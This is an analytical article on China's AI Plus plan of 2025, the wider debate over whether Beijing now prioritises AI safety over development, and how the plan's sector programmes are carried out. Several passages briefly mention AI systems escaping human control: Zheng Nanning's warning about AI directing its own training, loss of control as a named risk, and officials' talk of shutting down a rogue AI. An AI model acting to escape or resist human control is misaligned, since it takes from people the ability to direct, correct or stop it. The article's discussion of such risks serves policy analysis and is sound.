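# China's AI Plus initiative and the priority of development over AI safety

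## Chinese AI policy and the claim that China now leads on safety

AI Plus is the Chinese government's plan to spread artificial intelligence through industry, public services and daily life by 2035. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025 as Document No. 11, titled *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The plan focuses on diffusion, which means getting a technology into ordinary use rather than inventing it. Meanwhile, Chinese leaders have spoken more often about the dangers of AI and regulators have issued many rules for it, and some observers now say that China stresses AI safety more than Western governments do. Critics answer that AI Plus shows that Beijing puts development first. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because the Chinese word for safety covers more than the English one, and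 partly because neither "stressing safety" nor "putting development first" has a fixed meaning.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from attack or political threat. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may therefore concern the extreme risks that English speakers call "AI safety", the defence of a model against hackers, or the policing of politically sensitive answers. He writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning unclear, as does ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, in its issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

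In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of Communist Party leaders that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called for a system to oversee AI anquan. Sheehan noted that the call appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, while AI-generated content is covered in a separate section. On that reading, the Party meant large-scale threats to the public rather than unwelcome speech. But an official explainer then discussed jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. It remained unclear which risks the leaders had in mind.

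A March 2025 standard from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, uses "safety" in a very different sense. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, describes the standard in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for their models, refresh it every month, and guard against 31 kinds of risk. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, head the list. One set of sample questions, which its makers sold as a supplement to the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Western testers would recognize some of the other risks. The China Media Project infers that official "AI safety" puts political security first. That inference is hard to dispute for this standard,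 but it applies less well to the plenum's clause, which seems to concern something else.

A count of Chinese rules, standards or speeches on "AI safety" means little beside a Western count until someone has checked what each item covers. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the concerns behind a new state-led benchmark included data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which fall short of catastrophe. However, according to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, found in its latest annual report that concern in China had moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do.

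### Who makes the policy

The Party's central leaders, Xi Jinping and the 24-member Politburo, have the highest authority over policy. Xi is both the Party's general secretary and the state president. The leaders set the overall direction through plenum decisions and study sessions, such as the one on AI that Xi chaired in April 2025. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, turns that direction into government plans, including AI Plus.

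The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, coordinates AI Plus, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes AI in industry. MIIT is also affiliated with one of the country's main AI safety testers, a state think tank called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, has spoken in support of both AI adoption and safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a report on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, records Yu's warning there that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At an industry meeting the next year, Yu credited AI Plus with pushing China's core AI industry past a projected 1.2 trillion yuan, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*.

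Control lies mostly with other offices. The CAC first issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and it now requires many public AI services to complete a registration and security assessment, known as filing, before or at launch. It also works through TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes TC260's technical documents as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without new binding law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the committee has since set up an AI safety working group. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, deals with AI mainly as a risk of espionage and leaked secrets.

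Scientists have more of a say in Chinese AI policy than company executives do. Sheehan traces one phrase from a 2021  	document by an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which asked that AI remain "always under human control", to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which Xi used almost the same words. Experts' concerns reach leaders' speeches fairly directly, but to become rules they must pass through agencies that compete for the lead on AI governance, and a statement by one agency does not commit the others.

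### The reversal claim and its holders

The reversal claim is the view that since 2024 China has come to emphasize AI safety more than Western governments do. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine report, describes talks in Geneva in May 2024 at which American officials came ready to discuss the large-scale dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but the Chinese side turned the conversation to American export controls. The report dates the reversal to January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and dropped federal guardrails. A month later Vice-President J.D. Vance warned against "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference, and an American scholar of AI policy told the reporter that the United States had "completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China".

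An essay in *TIME* makes the fullest case. Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, was writing against Americans who say that their country need not bother with safety because China does not. Brian Tse, who founded and runs Concordia AI, offers these grounds:

- Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, said at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate "with confidence" unless the brakes work.
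- Xi warned the Politburo in April 2025 of "unprecedented" risks.
- The national emergency response plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Regulators require safety assessments before generative AI reaches the public, and removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market.
- China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the three previous years together.
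- The number of Chinese technical papers on frontier safety more than doubled in a year.

This evidence varies in weight. The speeches and the emergency plan show that top leaders are concerned, but they don't bind developers. The assessments are binding, but they belong to the same filing system as the CAC's question bank, so they are only partial evidence of attention to catastrophic risk. The count of standards is hard to interpret because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The papers address frontier safety directly, but they are stronger evidence about Chinese scientists than about the government.

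Other proponents make weaker claims. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) wrote that China's top officials "appear more concerned" with governing AI than American politicians do, a judgement that relies on what one Chinese expert told a meeting in Tokyo. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in the opening essay of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), writes that Washington is preoccupied with winning a race while Beijing keeps calling for a balance between innovation and safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, wrote only that China "cares about the same safety risks as us", which is a claim that the two countries' concerns converge rather than that China leads. The China Media Project quotes Clark's statement and doubts it.

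The comparison is mostly with the US federal government, which is a weak basis for judging "Western governments". It also leaves out state laws in California, Illinois and New York that now require top developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks.

The case that China leads on safety also draws on the 2025 World AI Conference. Li Qiang opened it with a speech about balancing development and security, days after Trump had unveiled plans to slash AI regulation, as Sobhan (2025) noted in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*. For the first time, one of the conference's main sessions dealt explicitly with safety. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond humans' ability to predict or control it. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals,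 including shared platforms for safety tests. Concordia AI has good reason to welcome such steps, but its assessment was restrained. It found that no body was charged with carrying out the plan and that little in Li's remarks was new since 2024. Although safety had a more prominent place at the conference, Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance, only one more than the year before.

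### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China can also point to an institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. Its organisers present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that Britain, the United States and others created to study AI risks. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. At the 2025 conference, an NDRC official, Huo Fupeng, confirmed that the government supports it.

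The association's role is narrower than the British and American models would suggest. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, concluded from dozens of interviews that its main function is to represent China abroad. It does not test frontier models itself, although several of its members do. The design lets China take part in global talks without imposing binding safety requirements that might hurt its own developers, and Singer and colleagues suspect that the wish to join those talks explains most of the official backing. In a follow-up for AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they reported that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It is not the domestic testing body that many observers had expected the Third Plenum's call for oversight to produce.

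The organization's Chinese name translates literally as "China Artificial Intelligence Development and Safety Research Network" (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络). It puts development before safety, while the English name reverses the order.

Geopolitechs expected a planned world AI organisation to replace the association as China's main vehicle for safety governance, but the association was still holding events in July 2026. At a closed workshop in Shanghai on evaluating frontier models, Yao told more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants that the main risks were misuse, long-horizon loss of control (in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system) and "cognitive erosion". *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the account by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, still describes the association's task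 as representing China in exchanges with safety institutes elsewhere, though it adds research on evaluation and work on standards. All this is good evidence that influential Chinese scientists worry about catastrophic risk and that the government wants them heard abroad, but not that any Chinese developer has a safety duty.

### What "safety emphasis" and "development-first" can mean

How strongly China appears to emphasize AI safety depends on whether one looks at what its leaders say, what its laws require or what its developers do.

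Leaders' public statements are the strongest support for the reversal claim. Chinese leaders were calling for brakes on AI and human control of it while the Trump administration was campaigning against regulation. The gap has since narrowed. After meeting Xi at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, as Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Chinese warnings also do not always express the fear that Western listeners hear in them. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control but ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely in the near term. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) also describes confidence in the state's power, with the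 attitude being that officials in Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible.

China has a strong claim to lead on the quantity of AI regulation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls its AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing at their core. The early regulations protected the state's control of information, while later ones cover labels on AI-generated content, companion chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* is sympathetic to the claim that China now leads on safety, but it calls the rules inadequate because they mainly address harms to consumers, children and businesses and do little about frontier risks.

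Developers have the weakest record of the three. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results out by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may test without publishing the results, and Thorbecke sees this habit changing in the last weeks of 2026.

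In its mildest sense, "development-first" means that growth ranks above safety, and few people dispute that this is true of China. Singer and colleagues call growth through AI the leaders' immediate priority. Policy advisers often cite an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which makes growth itself a kind of anquan (safety or security). This is compatible with the claim that China now leads on safety, because a government can rank growth first and still enforce strict rules, and a rival government may rank safety even lower.

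Critics need the stronger claim that safety gives way when it conflicts with development. Testing that claim requires an actual case in which officials delayed, weakened or did not enforce a rule for the sake of AI adoption. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders favour growth and flexible regulation when they feel technologically vulnerable, as they did after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and reassert ideological control when they feel strong. If that is right, one year's decisions are a poor guide to the next year's. It also matters which kind of anquan is at stake, because officials could maintain censorship while relaxing testing for dangerous capabilities in the same decision.

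The strongest reading, that China ignores safety, is false in general, as the filing system shows. It might once have passed as a description of policy on frontier risk alone, but even that has been hard to defend since September 2026, when Beijing explicitly added loss of control to its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document.

Three questions help to sort particular cases. The first is which aim the authorities put first. This is the easiest to answer but the least informative, since official phrases are formulas and, as with CnAISDA, the order can change in translation. The second is what duty was binding, on whom, and with what penalty. A law counts for more than a standard, and a standard for more than a pledge. The third is whether adoption slowed. A delay or a withdrawn product is the best sign that someone gave something up for safety, but the absence of one is harder to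 interpret. Sheehan judges that four years of Chinese regulation did not dramatically slow innovation, which may mean that the rules were well made, or that they seldom required developers to give up anything they wanted.

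## The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025

The AI Plus plan runs to about ten pages in English and sets no penalties. The State Council (2025) addressed it to provincial governments and its own ministries, dated it 21 August and published it five days later. In documents of this type, called "opinions", the leadership states what it wants and mostly lets officials decide how to achieve it. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, compares them to American executive orders, but says they are vaguer and have a much wider audience, including companies, investors and even parents choosing a degree for their child. Officials who visibly promote the favoured technology can expect better performance reviews and faster promotion, so what an opinion emphasises matters a good deal even though it is only loosely binding.

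### From Internet Plus to AI Plus

The name AI Plus comes from Internet Plus, which the State Council (2015) launched in July 2015 to bring the internet into farming, manufacturing, energy, finance and other industries. AI was a minor part of it. *NDRC and MIIT Provide Detail for 'Internet Plus' Action Plan*, a summary by the American trade group USITO, lists AI last among 11 fields.

Internet Plus set goals for 2018 and 2025 but no target adoption rates, and the last of its five basic principles was "security and order". The State Council told ministries to lower barriers to entry as far as possible and to supervise companies once they were operating. Internet Plus also listed the responsible ministries after nearly every task, with the lead agency first, while AI Plus names a single agency, the NDRC, for the whole programme.

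A three-year plan for AI followed in 2016. *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opens by presenting the plan as a way to carry out Internet Plus. AI became a national priority in its own right only in July 2017, when the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. That plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Much of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) concerns research topics such as swarm intelligence and brain-inspired computing. The Ministry of Science and Technology was in charge of carrying out the plan.

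The 2017 plan also set deadlines for safety measures. China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, its first AI laws and a capacity to assess and control AI security by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030. A separate section described supervision of algorithms from design to use, with an early-warning mechanism. The plan listed "robot alienation" among the problems for international study, apparently meaning machines that turn against human purposes.

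Meanwhile, the "AI+" label spread from the bottom up. Hope (2025), in *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, traces it through a 2019 pilot zone in Shanghai that paired AI with manufacturing and transport, and Beijing's 2020 work report, which promoted "AI+health". By the end of 2020, some observers thought "AI+ security" was the most fashionable version, and security firms used it to sell their products.

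The central government adopted the label on 5 March 2024, when its annual work report to the legislature announced an AI Plus initiative (Xinhua, *China to launch AI Plus initiative*, 2024). According to Global Times' *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024), the same report promised more research on big data and AI and internationally competitive clusters of digital industry. The 2025 work report repeated the announcement with an emphasis on smart vehicles, robots and manufacturing equipment. The NDRC then drafted the full plan, and the State Council issued it. Responsibility had thus moved from the science ministry to the economic planners, which fits a programme that is more about using AI than researching it.

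An NDRC official explained the reasons for the plan in an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. The official said that AI had proved useful for cutting costs and solving practical problems, and that demand for it was stronger than ever. But suppliers and users were poorly matched, and many projects failed at the "last mile" between a working product and its routine use. The official wanted reliable gains from applications to offset uncertainty about the technology and conditions abroad.

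### Targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035

The plan sets goals for three stages. By 2027, China is to integrate AI widely and deeply with six fields, and the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70 percent. By 2030, that rate is to exceed 90 percent, and the "intelligent economy" is to be a major source of growth. By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

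The two percentages are the plan's only numerical targets, and it is unclear what they measure. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), refers to the penetration rate of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications" (新一代智能终端、智能体等应用), which leaves the list of applications open. It also doesn't specify whose use counts. Geopolitechs takes the first target to mean more than 70 percent of people in China. Sheehan asked several people, including some Chinese with a background in law or policy, whether the rates applied to the six fields or to the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most added that the text was unclear. He considers the targets close to impossible and more symbolic than a real measure. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, also found no guidance on how to calculate the rates, though it thought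 the tight timetable would push institutions to start projects at once.

A vague target can still work as a signal. It may even work better, since every official can find something to report against it.

### Six fields and eight supports

The plan's main body covers six fields for using AI, then eight kinds of support. It gives many broad instructions for the six fields, some of them surprising.

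| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models and open datasets for research; AI combined with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G; new methods in philosophy and the social sciences |
| Industry | "AI-native" companies built around the technology; AI in design, pilot testing and production; smart farm machinery and plant breeding |
| Consumption | Connected cars, AI phones, home devices and robots; products that join AI with brain-computer interfaces |
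| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers; AI-assisted diagnosis; training in AI skills and assessment of risks to jobs |
| Governance | AI in government services and public tenders; early warning of threats to public security; monitoring of air, water and soil |
| Global cooperation | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity; open-source technology; a central role for the United Nations in governance |

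The eight supports, numbered 7 to 14, cover models, data, computing power, the environment for applications, open-source software, talent, policy and law, and security. Under the plan, publicly funded projects should release the copyrighted material they produce, where the law allows, and universities should consider giving course credit for open-source contributions. The government should also set up national "pilot bases", shared facilities where companies can test and scale up applications. The NDRC official named manufacturing, healthcare, transport, finance and energy as the first candidates for these bases.

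The plan's section on data calls for property rights and copyright systems "adapted to AI development". Sheehan reads this as encouraging Chinese judges, who had issued mixed rulings on the use of protected works as training data, to give developers more freedom. If he is right, the State Council wanted other people's rights to adjust to AI, which clearly puts development first, although copyright has little to do with anquan of either kind.

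### Where safety appears

Item 14, the last of the eight supports, is the main passage on the safety of AI itself. It covers models and algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications. The dangers it lists are opacity (the "black box" problem, in which nobody can see how a model reached its answer), hallucinations and algorithmic bias. The State Council wants to address them with advance assessment, monitoring, risk warnings and an emergency response system, combining government guidance with industry self-discipline. It also wants AI applications to be compliant, transparent and trustworthy.

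That list is reasonable for a hospital or bank buying an AI product, but it doesn't explicitly mention loss of control or people using AI to make weapons, though the dangers it names are only examples. The item also doesn't specify which agency is responsible for its tasks, which models developers must test, or what should happen when a model fails.

Item 13, on law, first covers funding through state investment, patient capital and government purchasing, then AI laws, regulations and ethical codes. It calls for progress on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, which commits the government to work on legislation but not to pass a statute by any date. The item ends with a call to "optimize" the filing system. In Chinese policy, "optimize" can mean making a procedure stricter or quicker, and recent history suggests the second meaning. Sheehan recounts that the CAC all but blocked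 the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of 2023, then made companies wait months for what amounted to a licence, and moved to a more streamlined registration from 2024.

The plan's most familiar safety language is in its passage on global governance, which calls on countries to jointly assess and respond to the risks of AI applications so that AI remains "safe, reliable, and controllable". The passage concerns international cooperation, with the United Nations as the main channel, and creates no tasks for Chinese developers.

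Elsewhere in the plan, AI is meant to provide anquan. In the section on governance, the State Council calls for a public-safety system that includes "natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots". AI should help inspectors prevent industrial accidents, rescuers respond to disasters, and police spot threats to public order. It should also strengthen the state's ability to protect and "shape" national security. Online, it should identify information precisely and deal with risks in real time. The passage is about as long as item 14. Hope notes that "social governance" backed by technology has in practice generally meant pervasive surveillance of the population. Some of these uses could save lives in mines and floods, but they increase the number of AI systems in use without making those systems safer.

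The plan includes a few cautions about particular uses of AI. The State Council wants AI to advance in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way in government offices and in an "orderly" way in medicine. It urges care in government offices in the same paragraph where it tells officials to carry out in-depth AI "social experiments."

The plan sets two percentages and three dates for adoption, but no numbers or dates for safety. Critics of the plan rarely mention that it also sets no numbers for chips, data, talent or open-source software. Safety stands out because it is missing from the list of dated aims, several of which are vague. By 2027, for example, AI should play a much larger role in public governance and China's system for open cooperation should have improved. These aims can't be measured precisely, but they give officials a year to work towards. The drafters did not set a date for a working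 emergency-response system, though they could have.

### "Inclusive and prudent" regulation, and fault tolerance

Item 14 also calls for regulation that is "inclusive and prudent" and sorts risks by category and grade. "Inclusive" means leaving room for products that existing rules did not foresee, and "prudent" means watching them and stepping in when harm appears. Grading allows stricter rules for riskier uses, and an official analysis of the plan, as summarized by SESEC, gives finance and autonomous driving as examples of high-risk areas that need them. The plan itself mentions finance and transport in a different context, as service industries where AI agents and smart devices should spread widely.

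Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes a closely related idea, "trigger-based regulation", in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert essays on China's latest five-year plan. Officials let a new technology run and intervene quickly once concrete risks emerge, often after a problem has become highly visible and politically important. Zhang credits this tolerance with much of the early growth of China's internet economy and says that regulators have since taken a similar attitude to generative AI. She also says that sudden swings can frighten investors, as they did in the earlier crackdown on technology companies. The approach has a safety drawback too, because waiting for visible harm works badly when nobody can reverse the failure. It works tolerably well for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because its operator can correct or withdraw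 it.

"Fault tolerance" comes from item 10 of the plan, on the environment for applications. Here it means that officials and managers who try out an AI application should not suffer for it if the attempt fails. Sheehan calls the effect "policy as permission". The plan brings little new money, but it gives enterprising officials some political cover to experiment. The NDRC official said the next steps include better trial-and-error mechanisms and opening government bodies and state-owned companies to AI projects.

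Most of the failures that item 10 excuses are probably mundane, such as a city chatbot that nobody uses or a factory system that never pays for itself. Excusing them is sensible if officials would otherwise be afraid to try anything. However, item 10 does not distinguish a project that wastes money from one that injures somebody, so any limit on which failures are excused would have to come from sector rules or the provinces. The plan makes haste slightly less risky for officials, and it offers no matching reward to those who delay a project to test it.

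### What the text can prove about priorities

AI Plus alone is not enough to judge China's attitude to AI safety, because most of the relevant documents are separate from it. It is an industrial plan, and it may leave out a subject only because another agency handles it. The NDRC, which wrote the plan, does not run the filing system or draft safety standards. The CAC's 2023 regulation of generative AI remained in force after the plan appeared. Hope records that the CAC announced an updated AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, three weeks after the plan. The NDRC official also promised to manage risks, though the first ones mentioned were the effects on industry and employment.

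The objection is reasonable, but comparisons with two other plans weaken it. The State Council's 2017 plan also promoted AI, yet it set dated goals for safety and had a whole section on supervision. One of those goals was due in 2025, the year AI Plus came out, but AI Plus does not mention whether China had met it. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a plan for one of China's largest cities, copies the 90 percent target for 2030 and also calls for a safety governance system and regulatory framework that are "basically" sound by the same year. That standard is not demanding, but it shows that a Chinese plan to promote AI can include a deadline for safety.

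The comparison with 2017 can be read in more than one way. China had almost no rules specific to AI in 2017, so a plan had to promise some. By 2025 it had filing, labelling rules and a body of standards, and the drafters may have seen no need to promise what already existed. The request to "optimize" filing supports this reading because it implies that a filing system was already in place.

AI Plus covers legislation, policing, schools and diplomacy as well as industry. It also includes an item on security, so its drafters considered safety part of the plan's scope. They gave it one item out of fourteen, with no date, figure or responsible agency. This is good evidence for the mild sense of "development-first". It does not show that safety gives way when it conflicts with adoption, because the drafters never presented the two as conflicting and so never had to choose between them. Safety's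 position at the end of the list adds little evidence, because security also came last among the principles of Internet Plus, and officials later treated the internet companies harshly anyway.

### The absence of general intelligence

The plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people across all kinds of intellectual work. Sheehan noted this soon after publication, and added that the plan pays relatively little attention to frontier AI in general. Its drafters were interested in what models of roughly the present generation could do for the economy and the Party's social and political goals. Sheehan quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote that the next stage of generative AI "isn't AGI" but "application scenarios".

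Julian Gewirtz, an American analyst of China, has suggested that the public stress on applications might be a smoke screen for a real focus on AGI. Sheehan, who reports the suggestion, agrees that outsiders cannot rule it out, but he argues that such a smoke screen would divert scarce resources to applications. China has limited money, chips, talent and official attention to devote to AI, and AI Plus looked likely to be the Party's largest effort to mobilize them for years.

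The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that Beijing has openly pursued general intelligence for years. It says that diffusion and frontier research reinforce each other, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. It cites a phrase in the 2017 plan about mathematical models for "data-driven general artificial intelligence", followed by a series of local efforts: a state-backed institute for general AI, founded in Beijing in 2020; municipal measures in 2023 to explore "new paths" to AGI; and a Shanghai programme of April 2025 that divided the subject into subfields. In its account, AI Plus completed the series by tying AI agents and large models to the milestones of 2027, 2030 and 2035, which made "applied AGI" a national benchmark.

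The local programmes are evidence that public bodies pay for AGI research, but the first and last steps of the argument are weaker. The phrase from 2017 occurs in one of eight entries in a box of research theories, and DigiChina translated it as "common AI", since the Chinese word can mean "general-purpose". The Jamestown Foundation itself writes a few paragraphs later that national policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI. AI Plus lists AI phones, connected cars and wearable gadgets among the smart devices it promotes, so China could reach the 70 percent target through better phones without getting closer to general intelligence.

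Other analysts also disagree about how much priority China gives AGI. The Wire China argued in September 2025 that the leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that most influential policy advisers did not expect it soon. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to strengthen many sectors, rather than AGI. CSET accepts that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society but denies that China has played down general intelligence. These views are partly compatible, because a government can support AGI research without organizing its national programme around it.

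The AI Plus plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), although Chinese leaders had already used the term. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between an imagined believer and an imagined sceptic, has both sides accept that the Politburo spoke of developing general AI in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The five-year plan of March 2026 included the term, but only in a modest invitation to explore "development pathways toward general-purpose AI", and that year's government work report omitted it. Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina collection, infers that Beijing considers AGI worth researching over several years but not urgent. This explains the pattern better than deliberate concealment does, since a government hiding its interest in AGI would hardly mention it in the five-year plan. Chinese developers also tend to mean something less ambitious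 by AGI than some Americans do. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), they define it as a system "smart enough to do human work", which makes AGI hard to distinguish from very successful diffusion.

The plan supports frontier developers without naming their goal, and that support matters more for safety than the omission. Item 7 encourages new model architectures and more efficient training, and item 9 supports AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. These measures would help a company trying to build the world's most capable model as much as one trying to automate a warehouse. Item 7 also calls for a system to evaluate models, but the stated purpose is to improve their capabilities, and neither item makes support conditional on a safety test.

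## How the plan is carried out and what the adoption figures measure

The AI Plus plan brings little new money and sets no penalties, so its effect depends on how others respond. Sheehan calls this approach to policy "call-and-response". The State Council makes the call by naming a technology as a priority. Ministries respond with plans for their own sectors, and provinces respond with projects and subsidies. City officials, state-owned companies and universities look for something to announce. Private companies and investors follow if they expect contracts, tax breaks or a growing market.

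Responses to the 2017 AI plan varied widely. Sheehan recorded that a district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people on camera, an engineering university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into a venture fund. He thinks many such projects were wasteful individually but together sped up the industry's development. He also admits that nobody can fully separate a plan's effect from growth that was already under way, and that officials sometimes claim credit for that growth.

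### From the State Council to the power station

Energy was the first sector to respond. On 4 September 2025, nine days after the State Council published AI Plus, the planning agency (NDRC) and the National Energy Administration signed a plan for the sector, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). The speed suggests that officials drafted the two documents at the same time. The energy plan went to provincial planning and energy offices and to the state companies that run grids, mines and oilfields. A follow-up notice on pilot projects, the National Energy Administration's *Organizing the Pilot Work of "Artificial Intelligence +" Energy* (2025), went to the same kinds of recipient. In April 2026 four agencies added the NDRC's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). It aims to bring more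 clean power to AI data centres by 2030 and more AI to the energy industry, according to Xinhua's *China to boost mutual empowerment of AI, energy* (2026).

Some provinces acted before the State Council's plan. Guangdong published its first list of "AI+" uses four months earlier, in April 2025, in a provincial notice, *关于发布“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）的通知* (2025). The list has 30 categories in four sectors: manufacturing, education, healthcare and *anquan* (safety and security), which is included as a market for AI.

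The central government has more control over the largest state-owned companies, because it or the Party appoints their leaders. Their supervisor, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), has published about 100 examples of AI use in 20 sectors for them to follow. One is a system at the steelmaker China Baowu that manages a furnace from mixing raw materials to removing slag, and earns tens of millions of yuan a year. Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* reports that these companies have also built more than 100 AI models for particular industries. A SASAC official promised to "balance development and security" up to 2030, but the only achievements listed were uses, datasets, computing power and models.

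A Chinese index of AI shares rose 1.32 percent on 20 October 2026, the day MIIT released a plan for the software industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). A one-day rise of that size proves little, but analysts at one brokerage read the government's wider programme as a promise of long-term support and funding.

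### Safety tasks in the sector plans

MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets out the plan for factories. Eight agencies drew it up in December 2025 and published it in January. The plans for energy, manufacturing and software all have numerical targets for adoption, but none is known to have one for safety.

| Plan | Main adoption targets | Tasks on the safety of AI | Number or date for safety |
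|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (September 2025) | By 2027: at least 5 specialised models and 10 demonstration projects; 100 uses explored; 100 technical standards | Research on explainability and the protection of models; "explore" a security governance system | None |
| Manufacturing (January 2026) | By 2027: 3 to 5 general models in deep use; 1,000 industrial agents; 100 datasets; 500 typical uses; 1,000 benchmark enterprises | Standards for grading, evaluation and emergency response; risk monitoring; regular tests by companies | None |
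| Software (October 2026) | By 2028: AI development platforms at more than 20,000 software companies; 100 flagship agent applications | None in ChinaTechNews' account, apart from compliance audits of vendors | First audits in the last quarter of 2026 |

The energy plan discusses safety throughout, mostly as something AI can improve. The NDRC wants AI to find defects in dams, detect dangerous behaviour on building sites, warn of trouble at nuclear plants and take over work at the coalface. These uses could save lives. The plan discusses the safety of the AI itself much less. The NDRC calls for more research into explainability, meaning ways for people to understand how a model reached its answer, and for a testing platform to support safe use. But it asks officials and companies only to "explore" that platform and a governance system. The areas it names for new technical standards are data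 governance, computing and the design of typical uses.

These precautions are thin given what the NDRC wants to automate. It encourages "black screen" control of oil and gas pipelines, in which the system normally needs little or no human input, and asks grid companies to explore using AI models to control the flow of power. China's ordinary rules on nuclear, grid and mine safety still apply, but many of them predate the large models that operators can now connect to the controls.

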